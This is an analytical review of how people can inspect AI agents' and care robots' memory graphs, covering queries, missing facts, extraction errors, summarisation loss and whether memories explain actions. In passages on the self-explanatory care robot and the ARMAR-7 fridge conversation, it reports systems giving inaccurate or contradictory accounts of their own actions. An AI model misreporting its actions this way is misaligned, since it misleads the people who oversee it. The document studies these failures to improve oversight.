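| laptop in office | Thu 00:00 | – | Fri 09:00 | Nicole |
| laptop in bedroom | Sat 11:00 | – | Sat 11:00 | Bob |

The standard query language for RDF graphs is SPARQL. An inspector writes a fact with question marks in place of the unknown parts, and the software returns every match. In simplified notation, the main queries look like this:

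| Question | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assistant record about the laptop? | `laptop ?relation ?value` | In kitchen, in office, in bedroom |
| Since when has it been in the office? | `(laptop in office) true_from ?date` | Thursday |
| Where does that information come from? | `(laptop in office) source ?source` | Nicole |
| What changed between Wednesday and Friday? | `?fact true_from ?date` or `?fact true_until ?date`, with the date in that range | Left the kitchen, arrived in the office |
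| Which claims conflict? | `laptop in ?a` and `laptop in ?b`, with different places and overlapping periods | Office and bedroom |

The query about changes uses the dates when facts began or stopped being true. To find out what the assistant learned in the same period, the inspector would search by the date each fact was added to the memory instead.

Somebody has to supply the query for conflicts with a rule for which facts contradict each other, because two different values aren't always a contradiction. A laptop can be in only one place at a time, but Nicole can like both cats and dogs. The query also misses conflicts that the system has already resolved. Zep would have marked the office report as ended when Bob's report arrived, so the two periods would no longer overlap. To catch a mistake by Bob, the inspector would have to look for facts that ended because someone else reported something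 different.

Someone inspecting the Amsterdam robot Leolani could reuse the queries that the robot runs on its own graph. According to Báez Santamaría and colleagues, these queries also check how new a fact is and how far the robot trusts its source. The EMISSOR format, which Báez Santamaría and colleagues designed for such robots, then lets the inspector trace a fact to the piece of audio, video or text behind it.

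Some graphs also hold information about how the agent has used its memories. In the Sarah example from Kim and colleagues, an inspector can see from the recall counts which of her two locations the agent has relied on more, but not which questions it used each one to answer, because the graph keeps only a running total.

### Why is a fact missing?

An empty result is harder to interpret. If the inspector asks where the laptop was on Monday, the graph returns nothing, and there are at least four possible reasons:

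| What happened | What the inspector needs in order to find out |
|---|---|
| Nobody told the assistant where the laptop was | A log of everything the assistant received |
| A message mentioned the laptop, but extraction missed it | The original messages |
| The assistant extracted the fact but didn't store it | A log of storage decisions |
| The assistant stored the fact and later evicted it | A log of deletions |

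A robot's log of observations also has to record when its sensors were off or pointing elsewhere. Otherwise, if the log has no entries for a morning, the inspector can't tell whether nothing happened or the robot wasn't observing.

An agent can decide not to store most of what it sees. The 49-room agent that learned what to keep did this, and its final graph had no trace of the facts it dropped. The researchers could count those facts because they had a record of the whole run.

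A log of deletions doesn't have to keep everything the agent deleted. Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, describe a robot memory that replaces each deleted entry with a placeholder, which keeps the period the entry covered and the first line of its summary. An inspector can then see that the robot was active on Tuesday morning and that it deleted the details, but may not be able to tell whether those details included Rosa taking her pills.

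### Comparing a memory with the true state

In the simulated 49-room world, researchers can check what the agent's memory lacks. Kim and colleagues did this for the last step of one test episode, using an agent with room for 512 facts:

| | In the true state | In the agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 49 | 49 |
| Objects that stay put | 18 | 16 |
| Objects that move | 18 | 6 |

Someone who had only the agent's graph would find all the rooms and 22 of the 36 objects. They couldn't tell that objects were missing unless they already knew the total, and the graph may even look complete because it includes every room.

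Kim and colleagues attribute the missing moving objects partly to eviction, since the agent has more trouble confirming where these objects are and some of the facts are displaced when the memory fills. But an agent with this much memory rarely has to delete anything, so it may never have encountered some of the 12 missing objects. The final graph can't show whether an object was evicted or never encountered, but a log of evictions could.

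The comparison counts objects but doesn't show whether their stored locations were still correct. The locations of the 16 fixed objects must have been correct, because these objects never move and the simulator makes no errors. Any of the six moving objects, however, could have left the room since the agent last saw it. The numbers also come from a single run and may be quite different in another.

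Nobody has a complete and accurate record of a real building's state, but partial lists can help reveal what the graph is missing. A care home's medication schedule, for example, shows which doses the graph should contain. Such lists cover only what somebody expected, so they would not reveal a fall in the corridor that the robot neither saw nor heard about.

### Measuring a conversation by its graph

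An inspector can also look at the overall shape of a graph. In 2022, Báez Santamaría and colleagues tested whether this shows how well a conversation went. They analysed nine conversations:

- six between students and Leolani
- one between Leolani and a chatbot called Blenderbot
- one between Blenderbot and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s
- scripted dialogue between two characters in the television series *Friends*, which they treated as one conversation

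The researchers extracted triples from each conversation and measured how the resulting graph grew from turn to turn. They tried 62 measures and selected 24. Some describe the graph's structure, such as the average number of links per node. Others describe its contents, such as how many times the speakers mention each claim.

An inspector could spot some problems quickly from the measures of content. Blenderbot and Leolani talked for 298 turns but produced only six claims, while the students' conversations produced between 14 and 27 claims in 45 to 83 turns. The number of mentions per claim rose steeply because Blenderbot kept repeating that it had a dog. After seeing these numbers, the inspector could read the transcript to find out what had gone wrong.

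Comparisons between different kinds of conversation are less reliable, because the researchers used different extraction software for them. The *Friends* dialogue scored zero for speakers' perspectives only because the software used on it doesn't extract them.

The students also rated Leolani's replies from 1 to 5, with two to four raters per conversation. The paper wrongly concludes that the ratings "highly correlate" with the best graph measure. Its correlation with the overall rating was only 0.194, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. An existing automatic score based on the text did worse, at 0.088, and graph measures beat it on six of the nine ratings.

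Even 0.194 may be too high, since the researchers picked the best of many measures after seeing the results. Only the six student conversations had ratings, and these came from three groups of students who had been advised on which sentences Leolani could understand. None of the short conversations produced conflicting claims, so the study doesn't show whether counting conflicts is useful.

The graph measures therefore can't replace human ratings. They seem better suited to finding conversations that need a closer look, or to comparing two agents on the same task. Baier and colleagues propose using the later version of the platform, which records each interaction, to compare how agents and their components behave.

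### When the graph is too large to read

The students' six conversations had about 400 turns and 119 claims, but they produced 81,631 triples, or nearly 700 per claim. Báez Santamaría and colleagues point out that many of these triples aren't factual knowledge. Most presumably record details such as who made a claim and in which turn. These details let an inspector trace a claim to its source, but they also make the graph much too large to read in full.

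Even a few hundred facts are hard to draw legibly. Kim and colleagues simplified their picture of the 49-room agent's memory by merging all copies of the same triple into one arrow, labelled with the number of copies. A reader can see, for example, that the agent stored Sarah's location three times, but not when. A supplement contains the full-size picture and a series showing how the memory changed from step 0 to step 99. These examples suggest that a single drawing stops being useful somewhere in the hundreds of facts, although neither study tested this with readers.

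For anything larger, people rely on queries or a language model's summary. Queries are exact, but the inspector has to know what to ask and which labels the graph uses. A query misses facts stored under a different label, and nothing in the result shows that they are missing. The nurse can ask a language model in ordinary words, but it may search in the wrong place or misreport what it finds.

### How robots answer questions about their past

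Robots produce far more data than people can read, so roboticists have worked on this problem for years. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) traces this work back to a 2016 system that used hand-written rules to describe a robot's route. Other researchers soon extended the method to kitchen tasks. These rules make it easy to check how a sentence follows from the log, but someone has to write new ones for every new kind of event.

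Later systems trained neural networks to answer questions about a robot's past. These could handle more varied questions, but some kept the past as latent state. In *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture*, Peller-Konrad, Kartmann and colleagues (2022) argue that robot memories should be open to inspection while the robot is running. They mainly want the robot's own software to examine the memory, but readable data helps people too. They compare eight designs, including their own, and four meet this requirement, but their group's earlier question-answering network doesn't.

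The 2024 system organises the robot's past as a tree with several levels:

1. raw images, sound and sensor readings
2. scene graphs, which list the objects present and how they are arranged, such as a cup on a table
3. events, such as picking up the cup
4. goals, such as bringing the cup to someone
5. summaries of longer periods, which a language model writes and then summarises again until a single entry covers the whole history

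When someone asks a question, a language model at first sees only the top entry. It opens the branches that seem relevant and closes any that turn out to be irrelevant. If the text isn't enough, it can have a vision model look at one of the original images. An inspector can follow these steps afterwards to see which parts of the history the model opened.

Bärmann and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks, joining up to 100 recorded episodes into a history of nearly two months. The results below are for a version of the test in which the memory received correct information about objects and actions:

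| Method | Fully correct, 5 episodes | Fully correct, 100 episodes | Tokens read per question, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole history as text | 32% | Too long for the model | – |
| Search a vector store | 10% | 5% | 12,700 |
| Tree without the higher summaries | 28% | 21% | 249,000 |
| Full tree | 51% | 25% | 5,600 |
| Full tree, with a worked example | 48% | 34% | 10,400 |

The higher summaries improve the model's answers and greatly reduce how much it has to read. But the best version gets only about a third of the questions about the long history fully right, although the tree contains all the information. Counting partly correct answers, it reaches 62%.

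The researchers also used 3.3 hours of recordings from a real humanoid robot, ARMAR-7. Using the tree, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 33% of 30 questions fully correctly and 73% at least partly correctly. When it read the whole history instead, those figures were 43% and 53%, and it needed more than 20 times as much text. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better with either method.

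The Gemini version gave 20 answers that were wrong or only partly correct, and retrieval errors contributed to 19 of them. For example, when asked about the last time the robot had grasped the milk, the model opened the record of an earlier occasion. The tree itself contributed to the error in seven cases, for instance because the only description in a summary was that the robot had "performed various actions". A person who inspected the robot by searching the tree directly, instead of relying on the model, could probably have found some of the answers it missed.

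### What happens when the robot forgets

The 2026 version builds its tree while the robot is working and deletes old entries. Every entry has a default lifetime, such as 15 minutes for a raw observation or a day for a goal. When an entry expires, a language model reads it along with a set of rules and decides how much longer to keep it:

`new expiry = old expiry + α × default lifetime`

The model chooses α for each entry. If it chooses zero, the robot deletes the entry. The model can also choose to keep an entry forever. The rules for what to keep are in plain English, such as one to always keep the exact time of a visit to the laundry area. A language model adds or changes rules in response to feedback, such as a user's complaint that the robot has forgotten who it met. An inspector can read the rules to learn what the robot was supposed to keep, which partly explains gaps in the memory.

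To test this, Bärmann and colleagues asked about an event after its details had passed their default lifetime. The system then received feedback that it should remember such events, and later had to answer a similar question. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers to the first and second questions:

| Memory | 5 simulated episodes | 25 simulated episodes | Real robot recordings |
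|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with forgetting and learned rules | 20 → 34 | 14 → 20 | 12 → 20 |
| Tree with forgetting, no learned rules | 20 → 14 | 24 → 22 | 8 → 14 |
| Tree without forgetting | 48 → 28 | 26 → 22 | 36 → 22 |
| Flat list without forgetting | 54 → 58 | 70 → 72 | Not tested |

The paper's headline claim of a 70% increase in accuracy refers to the rise from 20% to 34%. Feedback seems to help, but the simplest memory, a flat list that keeps everything, does far better. With 25 episodes, the flat list gets 72% of the second questions right, compared with 20% for the forgetting tree, and the model reads less than four times as much text per question. The researchers chose not to use it because the amount of text would keep growing over years of use.

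The feedback in these tests came from a program that turned each question into an instruction to remember. Real users may give vaguer feedback, or none. A nurse investigating an accident is also more like someone asking the first question than the second, because nobody told the robot beforehand which details would matter. On the real recordings, the forgetting tree answered 12% of first questions fully correctly, compared with 36% for the tree that kept everything.

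The researchers also ran the system on the robot ARMAR-7 for several weeks. In one conversation, a user asked whether the robot had reached the fridge, and it said no. When the user asked why not, it said it had never tried. When the user asked both questions together, it said it had stopped on the way for a reason missing from its history. The system searches the memory separately for each question, so one answer can contradict another. Someone who had asked only "Why not?" would have gotten the wrong idea of what happened.

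Language models can also hide an inconsistency in the record. *Building a Self-Explanatory Social Robot* (2025) describes a care robot that stores events and their causes in a table. When someone asks a question, the software looks up the relevant entries and a language model turns them into a friendlier answer. In one example, the record gives the number of people in the robot's path as both "three persons" and "more than four persons". The model's answer mentions three people and adds that this exceeded the safety threshold. But the record implies a threshold of more than four, so either the count or the explanation must be wrong. An inspector could notice the problem in the original entries, but someone who heard only the answer probably wouldn't.

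### Do people understand the agent better?

In *What did the Robot do in my Absence?*, Katuwandeniya, Tian and Kulić (2024) tested how well people can work out what a robot did. They asked 30 people about objects and events in 40-minute videos from search-and-rescue robots. Each person worked once with only the raw video and three times with an AI-generated summary as well, which was either selected images, a short video or text. In half of the study's design, the summaries were the same whatever the person wanted to know, and in the other half people could type in their own queries.

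People answered more accurately when they could make their own queries than with general summaries or raw video, but they took longer. Part of the extra time may come from the set-up, because people could play the video at up to eight times normal speed only when they had no summary. Selected images worked best, especially for questions about objects. This is weak evidence against text logs, because the model wrote the text summaries from the short video, not the full recording. But it suggests that an inspector should be able to open the images that a fact came from.

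*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing whether people can find faults. The researchers showed 24 people recordings of a household robot that failed while putting a cup in a sink. Participants had to say when and why it failed, using one of four displays: video, video with sensor data, selected images, or selected images with a written narration. The researchers timed them and concluded that narration helps people deal with failures more efficiently. But the test had only four failures, all from the same task, so it can't show how well narration works for other kinds of fault.

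Narration also depends on which moments the software selects. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used recordings that averaged about 1,018 frames. When the software kept about 250 frames, they included 74% of the failures. When it kept only the roughly 12 frames at which the robot moved to a new stage of its task, they included 57%. A person who relies on the selected frames may therefore miss a failure.

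In the care-robot study, 30 people rated three of the robot's explanations, including the one about the unsafe path, and generally gave them high marks. But the questionnaire was about clarity, completeness and wording, and the participants had no other kind of explanation to compare. The high marks therefore don't show that people understood the robot correctly or noticed the contradiction.

None of these three experiments tested whether people could predict what the robot would do next. None compared a graph with a text log either, so they don't directly support the idea that a graph helps people find faults faster. A fair test of that idea would put the same facts and deliberate errors into a graph and a well-organised log, then measure how many errors people found with each and how long they took.

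## How accurate and complete is the record?

One entry in the care robot's graph records that Rosa took her morning pills in her bedroom at 08:12 on Tuesday. The entry would look the same whether the robot watched her swallow them or its camera caught her raising a cup and its software guessed the rest. An entry is either in the graph or not, so the graph doesn't show how uncertain the software was unless the designers store that separately. A person can therefore read the entry correctly and still wrongly believe that Rosa took her pills.

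### Misperception and wrong extraction

Some errors start with the sensors. Suppose Rosa raises the cup, waits for the robot to turn away, and tips the pills into the sink. A vision model that receives only the images of the raised cup may describe the scene as "Rosa takes her pills". The graph then records an event that never happened, with the right person, place and time. Tests of memory systems mostly start from text, so they don't measure this kind of error, which a robot would make in addition to the others.

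Software can also misread what people say. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who has become fascinated by parrots and is reconsidering an old dislike of them, but the memory system stores "dislikes parrots".

Most benchmarks check only the final answer, so they can't show where an error began. Chen and colleagues instead checked the memory after each conversation. They generated long chat histories for 20 fictional users, listed about 15,000 facts that a memory should hold, and had GPT-4o compare the list with what each system stored. They tested both text memories and systems that use graphs. The longer histories contain the same conversations plus a large amount of irrelevant material:

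| System | History | Expected facts stored | Stored facts that were accurate | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Shorter | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Mem0, graph version | Shorter | 43.3% | 61.9% | 24.5% | 54.7% |
| Zep | Shorter | – | – | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| MemOS | Shorter | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Mem0, graph version | Longer | 2.2% | 41.3% | 1.5% | 32.4% |
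| Zep | Longer | – | – | 37.4% | 50.2% |
| MemOS | Longer | 81.9% | 43.8% | 65.3% | 64.4% |

Adding a graph to Mem0 barely changed its accuracy, probably because both versions extract facts from the text in much the same way. Nearly four in ten facts in the graph version were wrong. Accuracy was 87% for the facts that matched the researchers' list, so most of the errors were in facts that weren't on it. Most failed updates were omissions, often because the system had never stored the old fact. In the longer histories, Mem0's graph version nearly stopped storing facts, while MemOS stored more but less accurately.

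These conversations include deliberate traps, so error rates in ordinary use may be lower. Still, the results give no reason to assume that storing a fact in a graph makes it more reliable.

Even measuring what a graph is missing can be hard. An and Gentile searched their graphs for the expected answers to the LongMemEval questions. They found a match for 66% of questions when the graph came only from relevant conversations, and for 76% when it came from irrelevant ones as well. They call these figures lower bounds, because a graph can support an answer without containing it word for word. But irrelevant conversations shouldn't add correct answers, so some of the extra matches are probably coincidences, such as the right number appearing in an unrelated fact.

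The system answered at most 15.6% of the questions correctly, mainly because the language model wrote faulty queries. Prices, brand names and quantities were often missing from the graph. Everything the assistant had said was also missing, because the system extracts facts only from the user's messages. A nurse could not use such a graph to find out what the robot had told Rosa.

### Mixed-up people and wrong dates

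If the graph splits one resident into two nodes, "Rosa" and "Mrs Alvarez", a search for Rosa's missed doses will include every morning when the software filed her dose under "Mrs Alvarez". The nurse can investigate these false alarms. But if the graph merges two residents called Rosa into one node, one woman's dose can hide the other's missed dose, and the nurse will have no reason to look for it.

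The software can also group entities differently as it reads more. Jain and colleagues reported in November 2026 that one user's graph shrank from 19 nodes after the first session to 16 after the second. They attribute this to "LLM extraction non-determinism", meaning that a language model can produce different output each time, and say their model consolidated entities differently once it had more context. This was only one user, and the model had more text the second time, so the example can't separate random variation from the effect of the new material. A better test would build several graphs from the same conversation and compare them. Facts that appeared in only some of the graphs would be good ones for a person to check.

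Dates can be wrong even when the software follows its instructions. An and Gentile's prompt tells the model to assign a date without a year, such as "March 15th", to the current year. If Rosa says on 5 January 2026 that she fell on December 20th, the rule dates her fall to 20 December 2026, which is still in the future. A program could catch this error by rejecting past events with future dates. But if Rosa mentioned a March 2025 fall in summer 2026 without giving the year, the rule would date it to March 2026, and the program would miss the error because that date has already passed.

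Jain and colleagues' prompt has the model store the date of the conversation separately from the date of the event. It also has the model record vague dates without making them more precise, so "3 years ago", said in 2023, becomes "2020". This avoids the false precision of Zep's date rule.

### Details lost in summarising

A summary can be true and still omit an important detail. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a character called Thorne who builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory system stored that he builds them and keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When the model was asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, its answer was that he probably wouldn't but might tinker. The correct answer was no. Similarly, a care home's instruction that "Rosa may have a second painkiller only after six hours" could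 be stored as (Rosa, may have, second painkiller), without the six-hour wait.

*MemFail*, from May 2026, has 692 questions in five sets, each designed to strain one part of a memory system. The researchers tested three text-based systems (Mem0, A-MEM and SimpleMem) and one graph-based system, StructMem. For each question, a language model compared the original statement with the stored and retrieved memories to find where the information was lost. Its findings matched human labels in 98.4% of the cases the researchers checked.

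All four systems lost conditions when a rule was spread over several sentences of a longer text. StructMem did well overall on conditional rules and chains of linked facts, but very badly when a person had several compatible preferences, such as liking three kinds of hat, and the question required all of them. Most systems stored these preferences but failed to retrieve the full set. Using a stronger language model inside the memory system generally didn't help.

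The types of error are less distinct than the benchmark suggests. One system recorded that Pixel watches birds from a windowsill, but left out that Pixel does so only in the kitchen. Garg and colleagues call this a storage failure, although it closely resembles the loss of Thorne's threshold, which they call a summary failure.

Repeated summarising can make the loss worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied text memories, in which a language model draws lessons from past tasks and keeps rewriting them. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 first solved 19 visual puzzles without a memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating its memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it processed all the solutions together instead, it still solved every puzzle, so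 the solutions weren't the problem.

The fall from 100% may be exaggerated, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and some of those successes could have been luck. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy still fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting, even though the memory came from correct solutions.

The problem persists in newer models. When a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had full control of its own memory, its accuracy rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48% after 400 steps. Zhang and colleagues found that the rewritten lessons often combined different kinds of task or omitted the conditions under which they applied. A graph that only adds dated facts avoids this kind of rewriting, but one that keeps a running summary of each person may not.

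### Accurate memories that mislead

An agent can also draw a false conclusion from records that are all true. Suppose the robot has six records of an empty pill cup, and Rosa had taken her pills on each of those mornings. On the seventh morning, the cup is empty because she tipped the pills into the sink. If the robot concludes from its memories that she took them, a nurse who checks the six records will find nothing wrong.

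Tran, Huang and colleagues (September 2026) call this false memory in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, using the term more broadly than for an incorrect entry in a record. Their study used text examples, not graphs. In one test, the memory held six film reviews, and every positive review had the tag "[!]". They then asked a small Llama model about a negative review with the same tag. This is a counterfactual test, which changes part of the situation to check whether the model responds as it should.

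Their method, FAME, predicts whether the model will misapply its memory before the model answers, by measuring how its latent state shifts between the remembered examples and the new question. The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a misapplied memory than to a sound one. Guessing would score 0.5. FAME scored 0.92 in the test with tagged negative reviews and between 0.76 and 0.97 across all four controlled settings. On benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general reasoning, it scored between 0.72 and 0.86.

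Tran and colleagues argue that answers alone can't reveal false memory. They found that the model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, so the claim applies mainly when nobody knows the right answer. Using FAME also requires access to the latent state and a designer who knows how a sound memory should respond. It could help developers test an agent, but a nurse couldn't use it to check the graph.

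### When an agent stores its own conclusions

Agents also record their own statements and conclusions, and may later treat them as observations. In an example from the *HaluMem* benchmark, an assistant claims to remember that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user replies with thanks and mentions Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark. The benchmark includes many false statements by the assistant that the user never confirms. In the shorter histories, Mem0's graph version stored 44% of these statements and MemOS stored 55%.

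A different group (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) studied what happens when this continues for a long time. Their paper, *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, used a store of text records, not a graph. The store began with ten records about an invented company, nine of which gave a false figure. At each of 150 steps, a language model received eight randomly chosen records, answered a question about the company, and added its answer to the store, which kept every record.

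The share of false records depends on how often the model repeats the false figure. If a store has n records, a share f of them is false, and the next answer is false with probability p, the expected change in the false share is:

`(p − f) / (n + 1)`

If nine out of ten records are false, the false share, f, is 0.9. That share tends to rise if the model gives a false answer 95% of the time, and to fall if it does so 50% of the time. The model can therefore gradually correct a mostly false store only if its rate of false answers is below f.

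In 220 runs with five models, 173 stores ended up more than half false, 39 ended up less than a third false, and only eight fell in between. An average would hide this split. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model than those five, ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs.

Models repeated the false records less often when they had already learned the correct answer. In tests on real facts such as capital cities, models given only false records repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41% of the time for those they had learned best. A robot's language model can't have learned beforehand whether Rosa took her pills this morning, so the higher figure is more relevant to the nurse.

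The results also depend on retrieval. Replacing random selection with embedding search changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by up to 50 percentage points. A graph might behave differently. If it stores each triple only once, repeating a false claim 100 times adds only one fact. But if it counts repetitions as evidence, they can still strengthen the error.

### How errors combine

Small error rates matter more when a conclusion depends on several facts. Suppose the nurse asks whether Rosa can safely take a painkiller, and the answer rests on five facts about her allergies, other medicines and recent doses. If each fact is right with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is:

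`0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77`

Nearly one in four such conclusions would depend on at least one false fact. To be 95% sure that all five facts were right, the nurse would need each one to be about 99% reliable. At the 87% accuracy that Mem0's graph version reached on expected facts, all five would be right only about half the time.

If a conclusion depends on five facts that are each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right ranges from 75%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, if the errors always do. In practice the errors are often related, because wrongly merging two entities could affect all five facts. The reliability of a conclusion therefore depends on whether its facts come from the same message, sensor or entity match, as well as on how accurate each fact is.

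Missing facts need a different calculation. Suppose Rosa takes her pills on nine mornings out of ten, the robot never records a dose she didn't take, and it records 43% of the doses she does take, roughly the share of expected facts that Mem0 stored. If there is no record for this morning, the probability that she missed her dose is:

`0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.57) ≈ 0.16`

She probably took her pills, even though the robot has no record of it. If the robot recorded 95% of the doses she took, the probability that she had missed this one would rise to 0.69. The nurse therefore needs to know how often the robot fails to record a dose to judge what a missing record means.

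### Remedies and their costs

Designers can keep the original message, image or recording behind each fact for later checking, as the EMISSOR format does. Zhang and colleagues found that raw records can also be more useful to the agent than lessons it keeps rewriting.

However, raw records take more space and are harder to search. Garg and colleagues tested a memory that stored every conversation word for word. It avoided losing details through summarising, and it did best on conditional rules. But it was worse at collecting facts scattered across several conversations, and it used about as much text as the memory system that used the most. A sensible compromise is to search the graph and keep the raw records for checking, although this requires storing both.

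Keeping the originals is much less useful without provenance links, because someone would have to search for the right one. Links also show whether five facts came from five observations or from one message. They add data and make extraction more work, which is why An and Gentile link only entities to their sources. Jain and colleagues required at least 90% traceability before starting a trial of their system with managers. That is a useful standard to set in advance, but it allows up to a tenth of the material to have no traceable source.

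A record can link to its source and still be wrong, because the source may be unreliable. When Chen and colleagues labelled the records in their store by origin, the labels changed the outcome only if a record's origin helped predict whether it was true. For example, a nurse's direct observation and the robot's own inference should have different labels, but the labels help only if one is more accurate than the other.

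Confidence values can restore some of the uncertainty that a triple hides. For each preference or goal that a user seems to have, Jain and colleagues calculate:

`confidence = σ(0.5n − 2w(1 − w))`

Here n is the number of events that support the preference, w is the share that turned out well among those with a known outcome, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. One supporting event with a known outcome gives a confidence of 0.62. Five events that all had the same outcome give 0.92. The score doesn't depend on whether the model interpreted the events correctly. If the model misreads the same joke in five conversations, the resulting false preference can get a score of 0.92.

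When the researchers removed this scoring and related measures of evidence, their system's score on questions about preferences fell from 4.19 to 3.70 out of 5. On simple factual questions from LoCoMo, it fell only from 3.98 to 3.95. The confidence scores therefore seem useful for ranking preferences, but the researchers didn't test whether preferences with a confidence of 0.9 are right about nine times out of ten.

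Append-only storage protects old records from later rewriting. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of updating GPT-5.4's text memory over 400 steps of their puzzle test:

| How the memory changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model edits existing lessons | 43.2% |
| The model only adds lessons, and sees the old ones | 50.0% |
| The model adds and deletes lessons, but doesn't edit them | 64.0% |
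| The model only adds lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| The memory keeps raw records | 76.6% |

The researchers call editing the most damaging single step, but preventing edits raised accuracy by only 7 points. Hiding the old lessons from the model raised it by another 20, which suggests that the model's earlier mistakes also affected how it interpreted new experience. A graph may be more accurate if the model extracts new facts before it sees the old ones. The software would still have to compare the two sets afterwards, or duplicates and contradictions would build up.

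An append-only memory also keeps its errors. Chen and colleagues' store never lost its one true original record, but by the end of some runs it was one of about 160 records, and nearly all the others were false. Deleting records raised accuracy in the puzzle test from 50.0% to 64.0%. Marking bad records as withdrawn might provide some of the same benefit and still let an inspector read them, but neither study tested this.

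A system can also check each fact before storing it. This takes extra computation, and it can make the record less accurate if the system checks new facts against the memory itself. Chen and colleagues added a consistency check that followed the majority of what was already stored. Once most of the store was false, the check let in the falsehood and rejected corrections, and the store ended up 99.3% false with every model. More elaborate checks might do better, but the researchers didn't test them.

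Comparing the memory with outside evidence worked better, especially early on. In one experiment, 7 of 15 stores ended up mostly false without any verified records. Adding a fixed number of verified records reduced this to 6 stores when they were added at the end, 5 when they were spread out, and 3 when they were added at the start. The schedules ranked in the same order in a larger test with 220 runs each. A true record has more influence when the store is small, so a care home would do well to begin comparing the robot's records with the pills left in the dispenser as soon as it starts using the robot.

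## Does the memory show why the agent acted?

At nine o'clock, a care robot passes Rosa's room without reminding her to take her morning pills. A nurse later finds the pills in the sink, searches the robot's memory graph, and sees an entry recording that Rosa took them at 08:12. This false entry could explain the missed reminder, but only if the robot looked it up. The robot may instead have skipped the reminder because of an instruction not to wake sleeping residents.

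The nurse could be making any of four claims about the entry, and they need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The robot had stored the fact | The graph as it was at nine o'clock |
| The robot retrieved the fact for this decision | A log of the searches and of the text that reached the model |
| The fact influenced the decision | An experiment that changes the fact and repeats the decision |
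| The fact explains the decision | The experiment, plus the rule, instruction or goal that connects the fact to the action |

The graph alone establishes only the first claim, and only if it still shows what the robot held at the time.

A log of searches may not show what the model received, because software can shorten a search result before passing it on. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) describes a recorder that compares each memory with the request sent to the model, then marks the memory as fully visible, cut short or unknown.

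The third and fourth claims are easy to confuse. Suppose a robot skips the reminder whenever its input contains any entry about Rosa from that morning, even "Rosa asked for tea". Deleting the pill entry might change what this robot does, but "Rosa took her pills" would be the wrong explanation for why it skipped the reminder. An agent uses memory faithfully when its behaviour depends causally on the content of the memory it was given. Testing for this requires changing what the entry says as well as removing it.

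DeChant argues that explaining why an agent acted requires an accurate history of what it did. He also wants the memory to record how internal states, such as goals, interacted with what the agent perceived. A graph can store such facts. But if the agent's language model writes down its own goal, someone still has to check that the goal actually caused the agent's actions.

### Decisions that a person can recompute

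Some agents make decisions that anyone can work out from the graph. In the example from Kim and colleagues, the memory lists Sarah in both the living room and the kitchen, and an agent that reports the most recently added location answers "kitchen". A person can check on paper how each fact affects the answer. Removing the kitchen fact changes it to "living room", while removing the living-room fact or an unrelated fact about a floor lamp leaves it the same. The rule also explains why the agent answered "kitchen", since the kitchen fact was newer.

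Anyone checking why the agent gave an answer needs a copy of the memory from just before that answer, because answering changes the memory. When this agent answers "kitchen" at step 12, it updates the date it last used the kitchen fact. A rule that picks the most recently used fact would have given "living room" before the question, but it gives "kitchen" when applied to the memory afterwards.

Most language-model agents are at the other extreme. Software retrieves facts from the graph and adds them to the prompt. A neural network then computes the action in its internal activations, using both the prompt and what it learned in training. A log records which facts were in the prompt, but nobody can calculate the resulting action by hand.

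The learned controller that chooses among named rules falls between the two. A person who knows that it chose "most recently added" can recompute the answer, but not the choice of rule, because that choice depends on the whole memory. The fact about the floor lamp might make the network choose a different rule and so change the answer about Sarah, even though the lookup itself never uses that fact.

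| | Fixed rules | Network chooses the rule | Language model reads retrieved facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the fact stored? | Graph | Graph | Graph |
| Was it retrieved? | Recompute | Recompute, given the rule | Retrieval log |
| Did it influence the action? | Recompute without it | Recompute the lookup, experiment on the choice of rule | Experiment |
| Does it explain the action? | Yes, together with the rule | Partly, since the choice of rule is unexplained | Often unclear even after an experiment |

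### Retrieved memories often go unused

Xu and colleagues show that the memories an agent retrieves can have little influence on what it does. They examined 8,000 recorded attempts by an agent to fix software bugs, drawn from 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. The agent used three memory systems, one of them in two versions. A second language model read each record and judged whether the memories the agent received were relevant, whether the agent acted on them, and what happened as a result. Programs checked that this second model had read the evidence it cited.

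The judge had to rule out other sources for an action. If a memory advised running the tests and the agent ran them, that didn't count, because an agent would normally run them anyway. An action counted only if the memory supplied a specific detail the agent didn't already have, or if the agent explicitly credited the memory or changed course immediately after receiving it.

Most of the memories that the agent received had nothing to do with the task. Of the relevant ones, between 51% and 80% went unused, depending on the system. The judge found only 714 memories that the agent had acted on:

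| Result of acting on the memory | Number |
|---|---|
| Helped | 421 |
| Made no difference | 64 |
| Harmed | 16 |
| Unclear | 213 |

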